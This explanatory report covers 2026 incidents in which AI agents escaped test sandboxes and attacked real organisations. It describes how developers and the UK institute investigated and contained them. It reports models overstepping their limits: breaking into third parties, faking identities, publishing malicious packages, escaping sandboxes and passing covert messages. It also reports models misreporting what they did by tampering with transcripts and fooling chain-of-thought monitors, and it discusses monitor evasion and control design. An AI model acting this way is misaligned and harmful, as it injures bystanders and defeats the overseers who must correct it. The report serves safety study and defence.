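To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, and discovered the fourth incident in it. The mistaken belief about which tests were offline may therefore have affected the search as well as the tests.

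Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is only modest reassurance. A search that misses one incident in five would have a 41% chance of finding all four (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). The search's designers also already knew what these four looked like.

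Anthropic gives only the month for some events, so several of the delays below are ranges. The June date comes from the research model's reasoning, which includes the date on its system.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Detection delay | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August or early September | About 6 to 8 months | The run used up its budget |
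| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | April at the earliest | July 24 | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Opus 4.7 lost access and Mythos 5's session timed out |
| Internal research model | Apparently June | July 24 | About 3 to 8 weeks | The model stopped |
| UK AISI test | July 25 | July 28 | About 3 days | Staff shut down the runs |

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone looked. The first search took about a day, so running it every week would have cut the delay from months to about a week. That still would not have stopped any of the intrusions, because each run involved only about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earlier formula for expected loss can include this limit:

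expected loss = b × (D + g × min(T, R))

R is the time until the run ends by itself, and min(T, R) is the shorter of T and R. Reducing T makes no difference until it falls below R. Someone or something had to notice these runs within hours to limit the harm they did while active.

The formula does not account for effects that outlast an agent's run. Stolen credentials remain usable, and altered security settings remain in place, until the victim finds out. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not detected the intrusions themselves, and might never have known about them without the stored logs. Anthropic also used the logs to replay parts of the runs and investigate why the models had behaved as they did.

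UK AISI's delay was much shorter, at three days, but luck may have contributed. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so nearly all of the delay came before the alert. An agent that contacted its victims through ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer.

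### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) By this account, the models attacked real systems because they had been misinformed about where they were. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its most recent, had stopped after recognising a real company.

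By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described both a security failure and problems with the models' behaviour. In September, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

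In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results its commands had returned during the incident, seeing them one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only about one in every hundred actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

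A second experiment tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief that nothing was real was driving the attack. Researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. If the belief had been the main reason for the attack, weakening it should have made the model attack less often.

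Mythos 5 stopped using its original route only when it was told explicitly that it had reached the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

One weakness of the replays, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that they begin partway through a run, so the model may partly be continuing what it has already started. There is also much less evidence that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. The experiments are good evidence that the model reasoned badly, but only weak evidence that it was insincere.

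Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It already thought its target was real, so adding evidence of a long-established business barely changed how often it engaged with the target, from 69% of replays to 67%. Whether it had permission mattered more. A notice on the target system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

The replays also undermined the encouraging result from July. When researchers restarted the research model at the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they gave it a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Together with the early Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit, this suggests that a working way to quit might have prevented two of the four incidents, even with the internet connection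 open.

Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it did find that it had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The company had suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees preferred using the version trained without them. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A later comparison scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. A version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for Mythos 5.

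The September diagnosis adds to the July one. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

### Reenactments with other models

Anthropic built simulated scenarios based on the summer's incidents to see how other models would behave. An AI auditor simulated the outside world. One scenario was a capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant malicious software or break into a third party's system. Another set of scenarios used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

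| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But they took severely harmful actions at least as often as the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the first column is stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. The newer models did try to escape the sandbox less often.

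In a simplified simulation of that incident, no production model attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had deliberately trained one version of Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the view that rewarding cheating during training can make such attacks more likely.

The absolute percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave worse because nothing real is at stake, or better because it expects to be judged. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether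 better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' improvement.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's study of its incident, advises testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support that advice, since Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation. Testing in simulation also has the advantage that nothing the model does can reach anyone. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way before its release and found that it attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

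### The effects of a false belief in isolation

Testers who think a system is sealed have less reason to watch it. By the formula, a monitor that shortens the delay lowers expected loss by an amount proportional to b, the chance that harm gets outside. If testers think b is 0.001 when it is 0.2, they will undervalue the monitor by a factor of 200. Anthropic's practice fits this pattern. It had relied largely on how the environment was configured. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

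People can also neglect monitoring when they know a system is online, as the UK case shows. UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A false claim of isolation can mislead the model too. If a prompt tells an agent that it has no internet access, the agent can mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

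Instructions offer limited protection. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Better wording would not have removed the underlying tendency either. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In simulated versions of that test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 still often gave invalid reasons for treating its human targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Other companies' models produced similar results.

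A model's false belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested software that reads transcripts after a run, including the model's chain of thought, on the records of these incidents. The software flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. This weakens the case for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring. That case looked strong for OpenAI's agents because they wrote so openly about their attack, but Mythos 5 also wrote at length and described its situation incorrectly.

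In Anthropic's retrospective tests, a newer monitor that can block actions before they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic built it after the July disclosures, so these results warrant the same caution as OpenAI's. It is easier to establish whether a test machine is online, because testers can try to connect from it before the run begins. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

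## Offline test environments with monitors inside, autumn 2026

By October 2026, OpenAI had moved the training of its frontier models onto a saved copy of online material, and UK AISI had tightened its most capable agents' internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time. Both organizations wanted to cut agents off from outsiders while still letting their own staff watch them. Researchers had debated whether that is possible long before such agents existed.

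### The sealed AI and its answers

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They examined physical isolation, limits on what the AI knows and attempts to shape its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The main difficulty is that people want an oracle's answers so they can use them. An engineer who builds a machine from its design carries the AI's influence outside, however secure the computer is. An answer could also persuade its reader to release the AI. In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations with volunteers. Both volunteers had expected to keep the AI confined, and he persuaded both to let it out. He never published the conversations, and they are better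 evidence about people than about AI, but they are a reason to treat the human reader as part of the boundary around the AI.

Shorter answers are safer. An answer of k bits has only 2^k possible values, so a yes-or-no answer has two and a ten-bit answer has 1,024, too few to carry an argument or a working program. The same limit rules out most of what people would want from the system. A useful program runs to thousands of bits, and its reader can't easily tell what else it might do.

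David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that an AI is of no use or interest to people unless they can at least observe it, and that what they observe can affect them. A log that engineers read is therefore also a channel to the outside, though usually less dangerous than a network connection.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how to build a container in which people could test a human-level AI safely and reliably without knowing what it wanted or could do. They warned that the AI might tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into doing something dangerous. OpenAI's agents did tamper with their own transcripts in July 2026.

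An offline environment protects outsiders during training, but the developer then takes the model out and puts it to work. If training has rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, it may keep doing so after release. Unlike isolation alone, monitoring can reveal what a model is learning while there is still time to correct it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, then close monitoring once employees start using a model.

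### OpenAI's offline copy of the internet

Agents that will work online have to practise searching and browsing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes how the company now lets them practise without a live connection. According to Huxiu, OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of web pages, which the models then search and browse. OpenAI uses this arrangement whenever it trains its frontier models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

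The models can still run code and operate a computer, so OpenAI also limits what their programs can reach. On its Linux machines, each program runs in a container that restricts which files and processes it can use. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own operating system. A program that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, and one that takes over the virtual machine still has to get past the software separating it from the physical server. Firewalls around the servers restrict connections, and a permissions system controls who may use which cloud services. OpenAI designed this outer layer for cases where a model already controls a server.

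OpenAI keeps agents apart unless their task allows them to collaborate, in which case they may share resources. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) adds that the company has been removing shared services that might be vulnerable. Of the repairs, this one responds most directly to the July attack, in which a single shared package service let agents both leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

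The new arrangement is not an air gap. A user of the technology forum Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't simply unplug the network cable. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says it cannot yet disconnect completely because it still needs some outside connections to collect performance figures, record logs and manage identities. OpenAI does need these functions, but in principle it could run them on machines inside a sealed facility if it duplicated services it already runs elsewhere and sent staff in to maintain them. It therefore keeps the connections more because of cost and current engineering than out of necessity.

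### What an offline test leaves out

Saved pages make a test less realistic because an agent can read them but generally can't place an order or get a reply from another user. WebArena, an independent research project, uses working copies of a shopping site, a forum and other services, which testers can run on their own machines. If the task is to create a code repository, WebArena checks whether the right repository now exists. Someone has to build each working copy, so these copies cover far fewer sites than saved pages can.

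Neither method lets an agent interact with real people. That removes the danger to open-source maintainers and other bystanders, but makes the results less certain, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation.

A model that has met only copies of the internet in training might also expect a copy when it works for customers. Claude Mythos 5 often went ahead with its attack on a real system even when researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The idea that offline training would make this problem worse is speculation, but developers could test it by checking whether models trained offline are worse than earlier ones at judging such evidence.

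### Attacking the walls with OpenAI's own models

OpenAI red-teamed the new environment by giving its strongest models a great deal of computing power to attack the defences and find weaknesses. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

In some tests, run in a purpose-built copy of the environment, OpenAI gave an agent full control of the server hosting it and assumed the agent had already got past the monitoring. OpenAI also gave the agent source code, configuration details and documents about known flaws. In one of these tests, the agent reached the outside through a connection that the firewall allowed for a supporting service.

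A Hacker News user complained that OpenAI had handed over all the tools and was now pretending to be surprised. Another replied that a test of defences ought to favour the attacker. The disagreement is easier to settle if one separates the two things that have to go wrong:

P(out) = P(host) × P(out | host)

P(host) is the chance that an agent takes over the server in a given run. P(out | host) is the chance that it then reaches the internet. OpenAI gave the agent the server, which set P(host) to 1, and measured only P(out | host). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes over the server in 1% of runs and reaches the internet in half of those. The overall chance of escape is then 0.5%, or an expected 50 escapes in 10,000 runs. If repairs cut P(out | host) to 5%, the expected number falls to five.

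The test is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would escape in practice, but it does show where the outer layer needs repair. Its estimate of the second term could be too high or too low. The documents made the agent's job easier than usual, but an agent that takes over a server by itself may be more skilled or persistent than a typical agent that testers place there.

OpenAI also tested whether two agents could pass messages to each other. The agents ran in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer, with no network link and no file that both could write to. One agent sent a message through its effects on the shared hardware, and the other read it. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, a term Butler Lampson introduced in 1973 for paths that nobody built to carry information. In most of these tests, researchers had given the agents hints about how to communicate.

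Even a slow covert channel can matter. At an assumed rate of one bit a second, an agent could pass on a 16-character password (128 bits) in about two minutes. The July attack grew because agents pooled what they found, and a slow link could be enough to spread one agent's discovery. Giving every agent its own physical machine would close this particular route but would be expensive.

OpenAI has repaired the problems it found and added monitoring for these kinds of communication. Outsiders can do little to check how serious the findings were. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said that AI companies may exaggerate such risks, but that underestimating them could do more harm. His point supports repairing a firewall more strongly than it supports accepting a company's account of how well the repairs work.

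### Conditions for restarting training

OpenAI interrupted its research several times while it made these changes. Just after the July attack, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It let each type of work resume only after a separate review. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

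On September 20, a research model in an OpenAI training sandbox found an indirect route to a public chatbot and asked it for help with its task. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that OpenAI responded by pausing further reinforcement learning of its latest internal model. On October 23, the company announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had first tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training.

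Some of the requirements that OpenAI set in August are easier to check than others. Red-teamers can directly test the requirement that breaking into a single task or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also required stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. It planned to gather some of that evidence in smaller runs before starting its largest one, but how much is enough remains a matter of judgement.

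The September leak came about a month after OpenAI published these requirements. In August it had only begun to put the new security standards in place, so the leak may have happened because that work was unfinished rather than because the standards were poor. Either way, written requirements are not enough until engineers have applied them to every environment in use.

Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, asks whether the company that lost control should alone decide when to try again. The company knows its systems best, but it also loses money with every day of delay. As a compromise, the company could gather the evidence and an outside body could check it before training restarts. UK AISI had some help of this kind when it resumed its own tests, working on the changes with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence body. This was not fully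 independent review, because both organisations belong to the same government.

### The UK institute's new controls

Unlike OpenAI, UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that before resuming them it would tighten control of internet access, add real-time monitoring, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments. By October 1, it had made those changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

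The changes match the main weaknesses of the July test, which were faulty instructions to the agents and an open connection that no dedicated monitor was watching. Better monitoring would not have corrected the instructions.

UK AISI has also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. This work may matter as much as the technical controls, because the institute had been slow to reconsider its agents' internet access.

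On July 7, AISI described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Eighteen days later, it began the evaluation in which agents misused access that it had deliberately given them. Such a search is unlikely to flag deliberately granted access because it looks for accidental openings.

The institute calls the completed work a first phase, and some evaluations had still not resumed in October. Internet access had let agents download tools as a criminal would, so the tighter controls may lead the institute to underestimate what a criminal could do with a model. Testers can supply tools in advance, but an agent may need one they didn't think of.

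The new monitoring could also become less effective over time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute will have to keep testing its monitors against newer models.

### Monitors inside the boundary

A developer can still monitor an agent whose sandbox is cut off from the internet. The model generates its reasoning and commands on one set of computers, and the sandbox carries out the commands on another. OpenAI, for example, describes its sandboxes as cloud-based virtual machines that carry out a model's chosen actions. A monitor placed alongside the model can read its reasoning and commands even if the sandbox has no outside connection.

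In OpenAI's current system, automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. On a fixed computing budget, the company could therefore run about 17% less work than without monitors (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17).

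**Local logs.** Operators can store a full record inside the isolated environment, but the agent must not be able to edit it. The computer running the model or hosting the virtual machine is a safer place to write the log than the sandbox itself. Operators can also make later changes easy to detect by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the new entry, h(i−1) is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. Changing an old entry would change every fingerprint after it. The method uses storage and requires someone to check the fingerprints. It cannot correct an entry that was false when the computer recorded it, as when OpenAI's agents displayed one command while running another.

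A data diode that only sends data outward can carry logs to reviewers elsewhere, but any stolen password or private file in a log leaves with it. Operators can reduce that risk by keeping the full log inside and sending only its latest cryptographic fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Reviewers could later confirm that nobody had changed the log since the fingerprint was sent, but until then they would not know what the agent was doing.

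The reporting link also needs protection, because in OpenAI's red-teaming an agent got out through a connection for a supporting service. The agent could also attack the monitor at the other end, because the monitor reads text that the agent wrote. Green notes that OpenAI has published evidence of self-replicating prompt injections, text that causes a model reading it to pass it on, though he had not seen one in the wild. Any log an AI monitor reads could contain such text. A monitor that can raise an alarm but has no other tools, passwords or network access is therefore safer.

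On-site reviewers can examine sensitive logs that should never leave the facility. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, and that reviewer would still fall behind. OpenAI's agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about six days, and looking at each for ten seconds would take more than 194 hours. In practice, AI monitors have to do most of the reading and choose what people see.

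Isolation doesn't hide the reviewers from the agent. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can identify who will read its logs is better placed to mislead or persuade them, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

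**Automatic stops.** If the reporting link carries data only outward, operators can't use it to send a stop command, so something inside the environment has to end the run. One option is to let a run continue only while it receives a signal from a working monitor, so that it stops if the agent disables the monitor. False alarms are the main drawback, but operators can limit the disruption by saving the virtual machine's state and resuming the run after a check. The saved state also preserves evidence.

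Human decisions are slower. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false positive, so a pause may take up to an hour. This is still much faster than the company's response on July 19, but an hour may be long enough for a group of agents to do serious damage.

The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using credentials that expire quickly. If a password lasts only an hour, its theft does limited damage even if no monitor detects it. However, longer tests need new credentials as they run, and the service that issues them becomes another part of the boundary to defend.

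### Whether stronger walls are enough

Some security experts want to go further than OpenAI has. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach after the July attack that air-gapping "isn't optional anymore". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that developers should "definitely" consider it. Both men work for firms that sell security services, but OpenAI's later red-teaming supports their argument. The agent got out through a permitted connection that an air gap would have removed.

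Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still try to find holes. Her argument applies more strongly to firewalls and virtual machines than to air gaps, because a more skilled hacker can find more flaws in software but gains much less when there is no network connection. Even with an air gap, an agent could still affect the outside world through the people who carry data across it, the reviewers who read the logs, and the trained model that eventually comes out.

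OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This could offset some of the agents' growing skill, since the company can attack its own environment first, with full knowledge of how it works. It then has to fix the flaws it finds before other agents exploit them, and its record on that is poor. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it didn't patch a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks.

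Green describes his post on whether sandboxing is sufficient as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. He begins with a discouraging record of incidents, including the July escape. Outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites, so he thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

That record is better evidence of how companies have run their sandboxes than of how secure a sandbox could be. A well-run company could have avoided a maintenance failure such as an unpatched server. But companies will keep making some of these mistakes, so a plan that depends on flawless maintenance is unsafe. An air gap is less exposed to this problem because it has fewer parts to maintain.

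Verma (2026), writing for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, emphasises detection instead in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. Verma argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock agents down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In Verma's view, people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. The weakening UK AISI found in its own tests supports the claim about detection, as does the acknowledgement in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

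Removing a test machine's network cable blocks traffic whether or not anyone is watching. But without checks, people may not know whether the cable has really been removed, as Anthropic found with its test machines. Weak detection matters most for problems that a network boundary cannot prevent, such as agents cooperating inside it or a model learning to cheat before its release.

If agents get better at breaking out while also becoming harder to monitor, developers will depend more on the agents' motives. Cotra wants companies, researchers and governments to develop the science and minimum standards needed to keep models from being motivated to cheat on tests, under rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is more cautious and says the institute hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal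 standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements. Meanwhile, a developer that accepts long pauses and pays for extensive monitoring has to compete with others that may do neither.

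## Models run by their developer and models anyone can download

A developer that releases a model gives up isolating it from the public but still decides how much of the public's use it can watch. A model run by its developer is the clearest example of a system that is both connected and watched. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model may have only one user and little contact with the outside world, but nobody can watch or recall all the copies.

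### What a developer can do while it hosts the model

After OpenAI releases a model to the public, it relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, classifiers and later investigations, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November 2026 account of its safeguards. A classifier is software that sorts requests or actions by risk and can block dangerous ones before the model answers or acts.

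Developers also have milder options than blocking a request. The trade publication SC Media reports that OpenAI may pass a suspicious prompt to a less capable model or send the case for review. The review, done by both software and people, takes into account how severe the behaviour is and whether the user has done it before.

Reviewing an agent's actions also matters because an agent can do harm that its user never asked for. OpenAI warns that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause damage through unauthorised actions even if no user is malicious. It therefore monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this wider monitoring may miss more of what the model does.

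Some misuse only becomes visible later. OpenAI's AI agents and human reviewers review customers' past use for hacking, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers, and misbehaviour by the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot do.

Suppose a group divides its work among ten accounts, each with a 10% chance of attracting attention in a given week. The chance that at least one of them does is

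1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If investigators can link the accounts, one careless user may expose the whole group; otherwise they suspend one account and leave nine working. The calculation uses invented numbers and treats the accounts as independent, but it shows why logs that cover many users help investigators so much.

The developer can also change the safeguards for everyone at once or withdraw the model. OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for managing research jobs, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to halt it. OpenAI built the system for research rather than for customers, but it gives an idea of how fast a company can stop a model on its own machines. The decision to stop one is likely to take longer, since withdrawing a popular model cuts off honest customers as well as abusers. Delaying a release is easier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after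 security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### An espionage campaign on a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

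The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They split the campaign into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

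Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the attack involved thousands of requests, at several operations per second. No single request reveals such a pattern, so a developer can recognise it only by monitoring use over time.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the campaign extended. It suspended accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so it is unclear how long detection took, but it acknowledges that the deception gave the group enough time to launch its attacks.

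A monitor at Anthropic probably had little chance of saving the first victims. In one example from the campaign, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and look around inside. In another, it took two to six hours to enter a database, copy the contents and sort them by intelligence value. With the operators' brief reviews, the two stages add up to about 3 to 10.5 hours, not counting movement through the network in between. An alarm would have to come on the same day to protect the first organisation's data. But the group had some 30 targets, so a slower alarm could still protect those it had not yet reached.

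Suspending the accounts did not undo the intrusions either. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its continuing access to the victims' systems, which they could have used without Claude. Warning the victims may therefore have done more good than suspending the accounts, and Anthropic could warn them because it had records of whom the group had attacked.

The case is good evidence that a developer can catch a skilled group even after the group has deceived its model. It doesn't show how often that happens, because a campaign that Anthropic missed would not appear in its reports. Anthropic also points out that it can see only how people use Claude. If the same group had downloaded a model instead, the main chance of detecting the campaign would have been the victims' own defences.

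### What honest users give up

To find misuse, a developer has to be able to examine what its customers send, most of which is innocent. It may include medical records, unpublished code or a lawyer's notes on a case. Customers who trust the developer's current intentions can still object, because thieves may steal stored records, a court may demand them, and later managers may use them for something else. People may also avoid asking about an illness or a political question if they think a stranger could read what they write.

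The espionage case raises its own privacy problem. Claude sorted large amounts of stolen data for the group, so the victims' secrets passed through Anthropic's systems. The records that let Anthropic warn those organisations may have contained those same secrets.

Large customers can negotiate for less monitoring. Some developers agree not to store a business customer's requests or the model's answers after it responds, an arrangement called zero data retention. A developer that wants banks and hospitals as customers has a strong reason to offer this, because a rival may win the contract by monitoring less. Military customers can go further and run a model on a classified network.

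A developer that stores no data can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but investigators won't have the history they need to recognise a campaign made up of harmless-looking requests, like the espionage group's. Even a developer that stores data for a limited time can lose the beginning of a campaign. If it keeps logs for 30 days and notices an attack on day 50, it has already deleted the logs from the first 20 days, which may have shown who the first victims were.

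Developers can reduce the intrusion without giving up all the evidence. They can have software read everything and show staff only what it flags, or delete ordinary requests quickly and keep suspicious ones longer. They can also limit zero data retention to customers they have checked. But the software can still miss something suspicious, and someone can steal a checked customer's account.

### Defenders who move to models that developers cannot see

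Safeguards also hinder honest people whose work resembles an attack. This is why Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM 5.2 during the July 2026 break-in. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. It calls this kind of setback a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face, and it recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse their requests.

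One of its suggested remedies is a gateway that sends most work to a hosted model and passes any refused request to an unrestricted model that the security team controls. This would help the team but send the requests that most worry the developer to a model the developer cannot monitor. The team could keep its own logs, but nobody could compare them with other organisations' logs. Developers might also become worse at telling attack from defence if fewer defenders used their models.

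Attackers, too, can move to models they run themselves. Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored groups did this to continue their research after being banned from hosted models. Talos gives no details, and Cisco sells security products, but the claim is plausible because a banned group has few other options. If it is right, a banned group loses only the advantage the hosted model has over the best model it can run itself.

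Developers can respond by verifying defenders' identities and placing fewer restrictions on them. OpenAI offers greater capabilities to vetted users through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. Other users face tighter limits because attackers and defenders can use the same skills. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra, during testing, found two previously unknown software flaws and used them together. A defender would want to find those flaws to fix them.

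A vetting programme works best if it starts with organisations whose security work protects many others, such as software suppliers. It is slower and less useful for schools and small hospitals, which may be frequent targets of ransomware but have nobody qualified to apply or to use the model safely. If they cannot get a capable model from its developer, they may download one.

### The case for open weights

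Many people download models for reasons unrelated to avoiding scrutiny. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patients' records without sending them to anyone. This answers the privacy objection better than any retention agreement, because the hospital does not have to rely on the developer's promise.

Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internal activity, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. With a hosted model, they depend on the access the developer grants, and the developer may change or retire the version they studied. However, researchers who can inspect an open model still don't know what other people are doing with their copies.

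The third argument is independence from a few companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning the cost of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cisco Talos warns that a supplier's change of policy can disrupt a security team's work overnight. The monitoring that lets a company catch spies also lets it decide which uses are acceptable and whom to cut off. If only a few companies host good models, a user whom one of them suspends by mistake has few alternatives.

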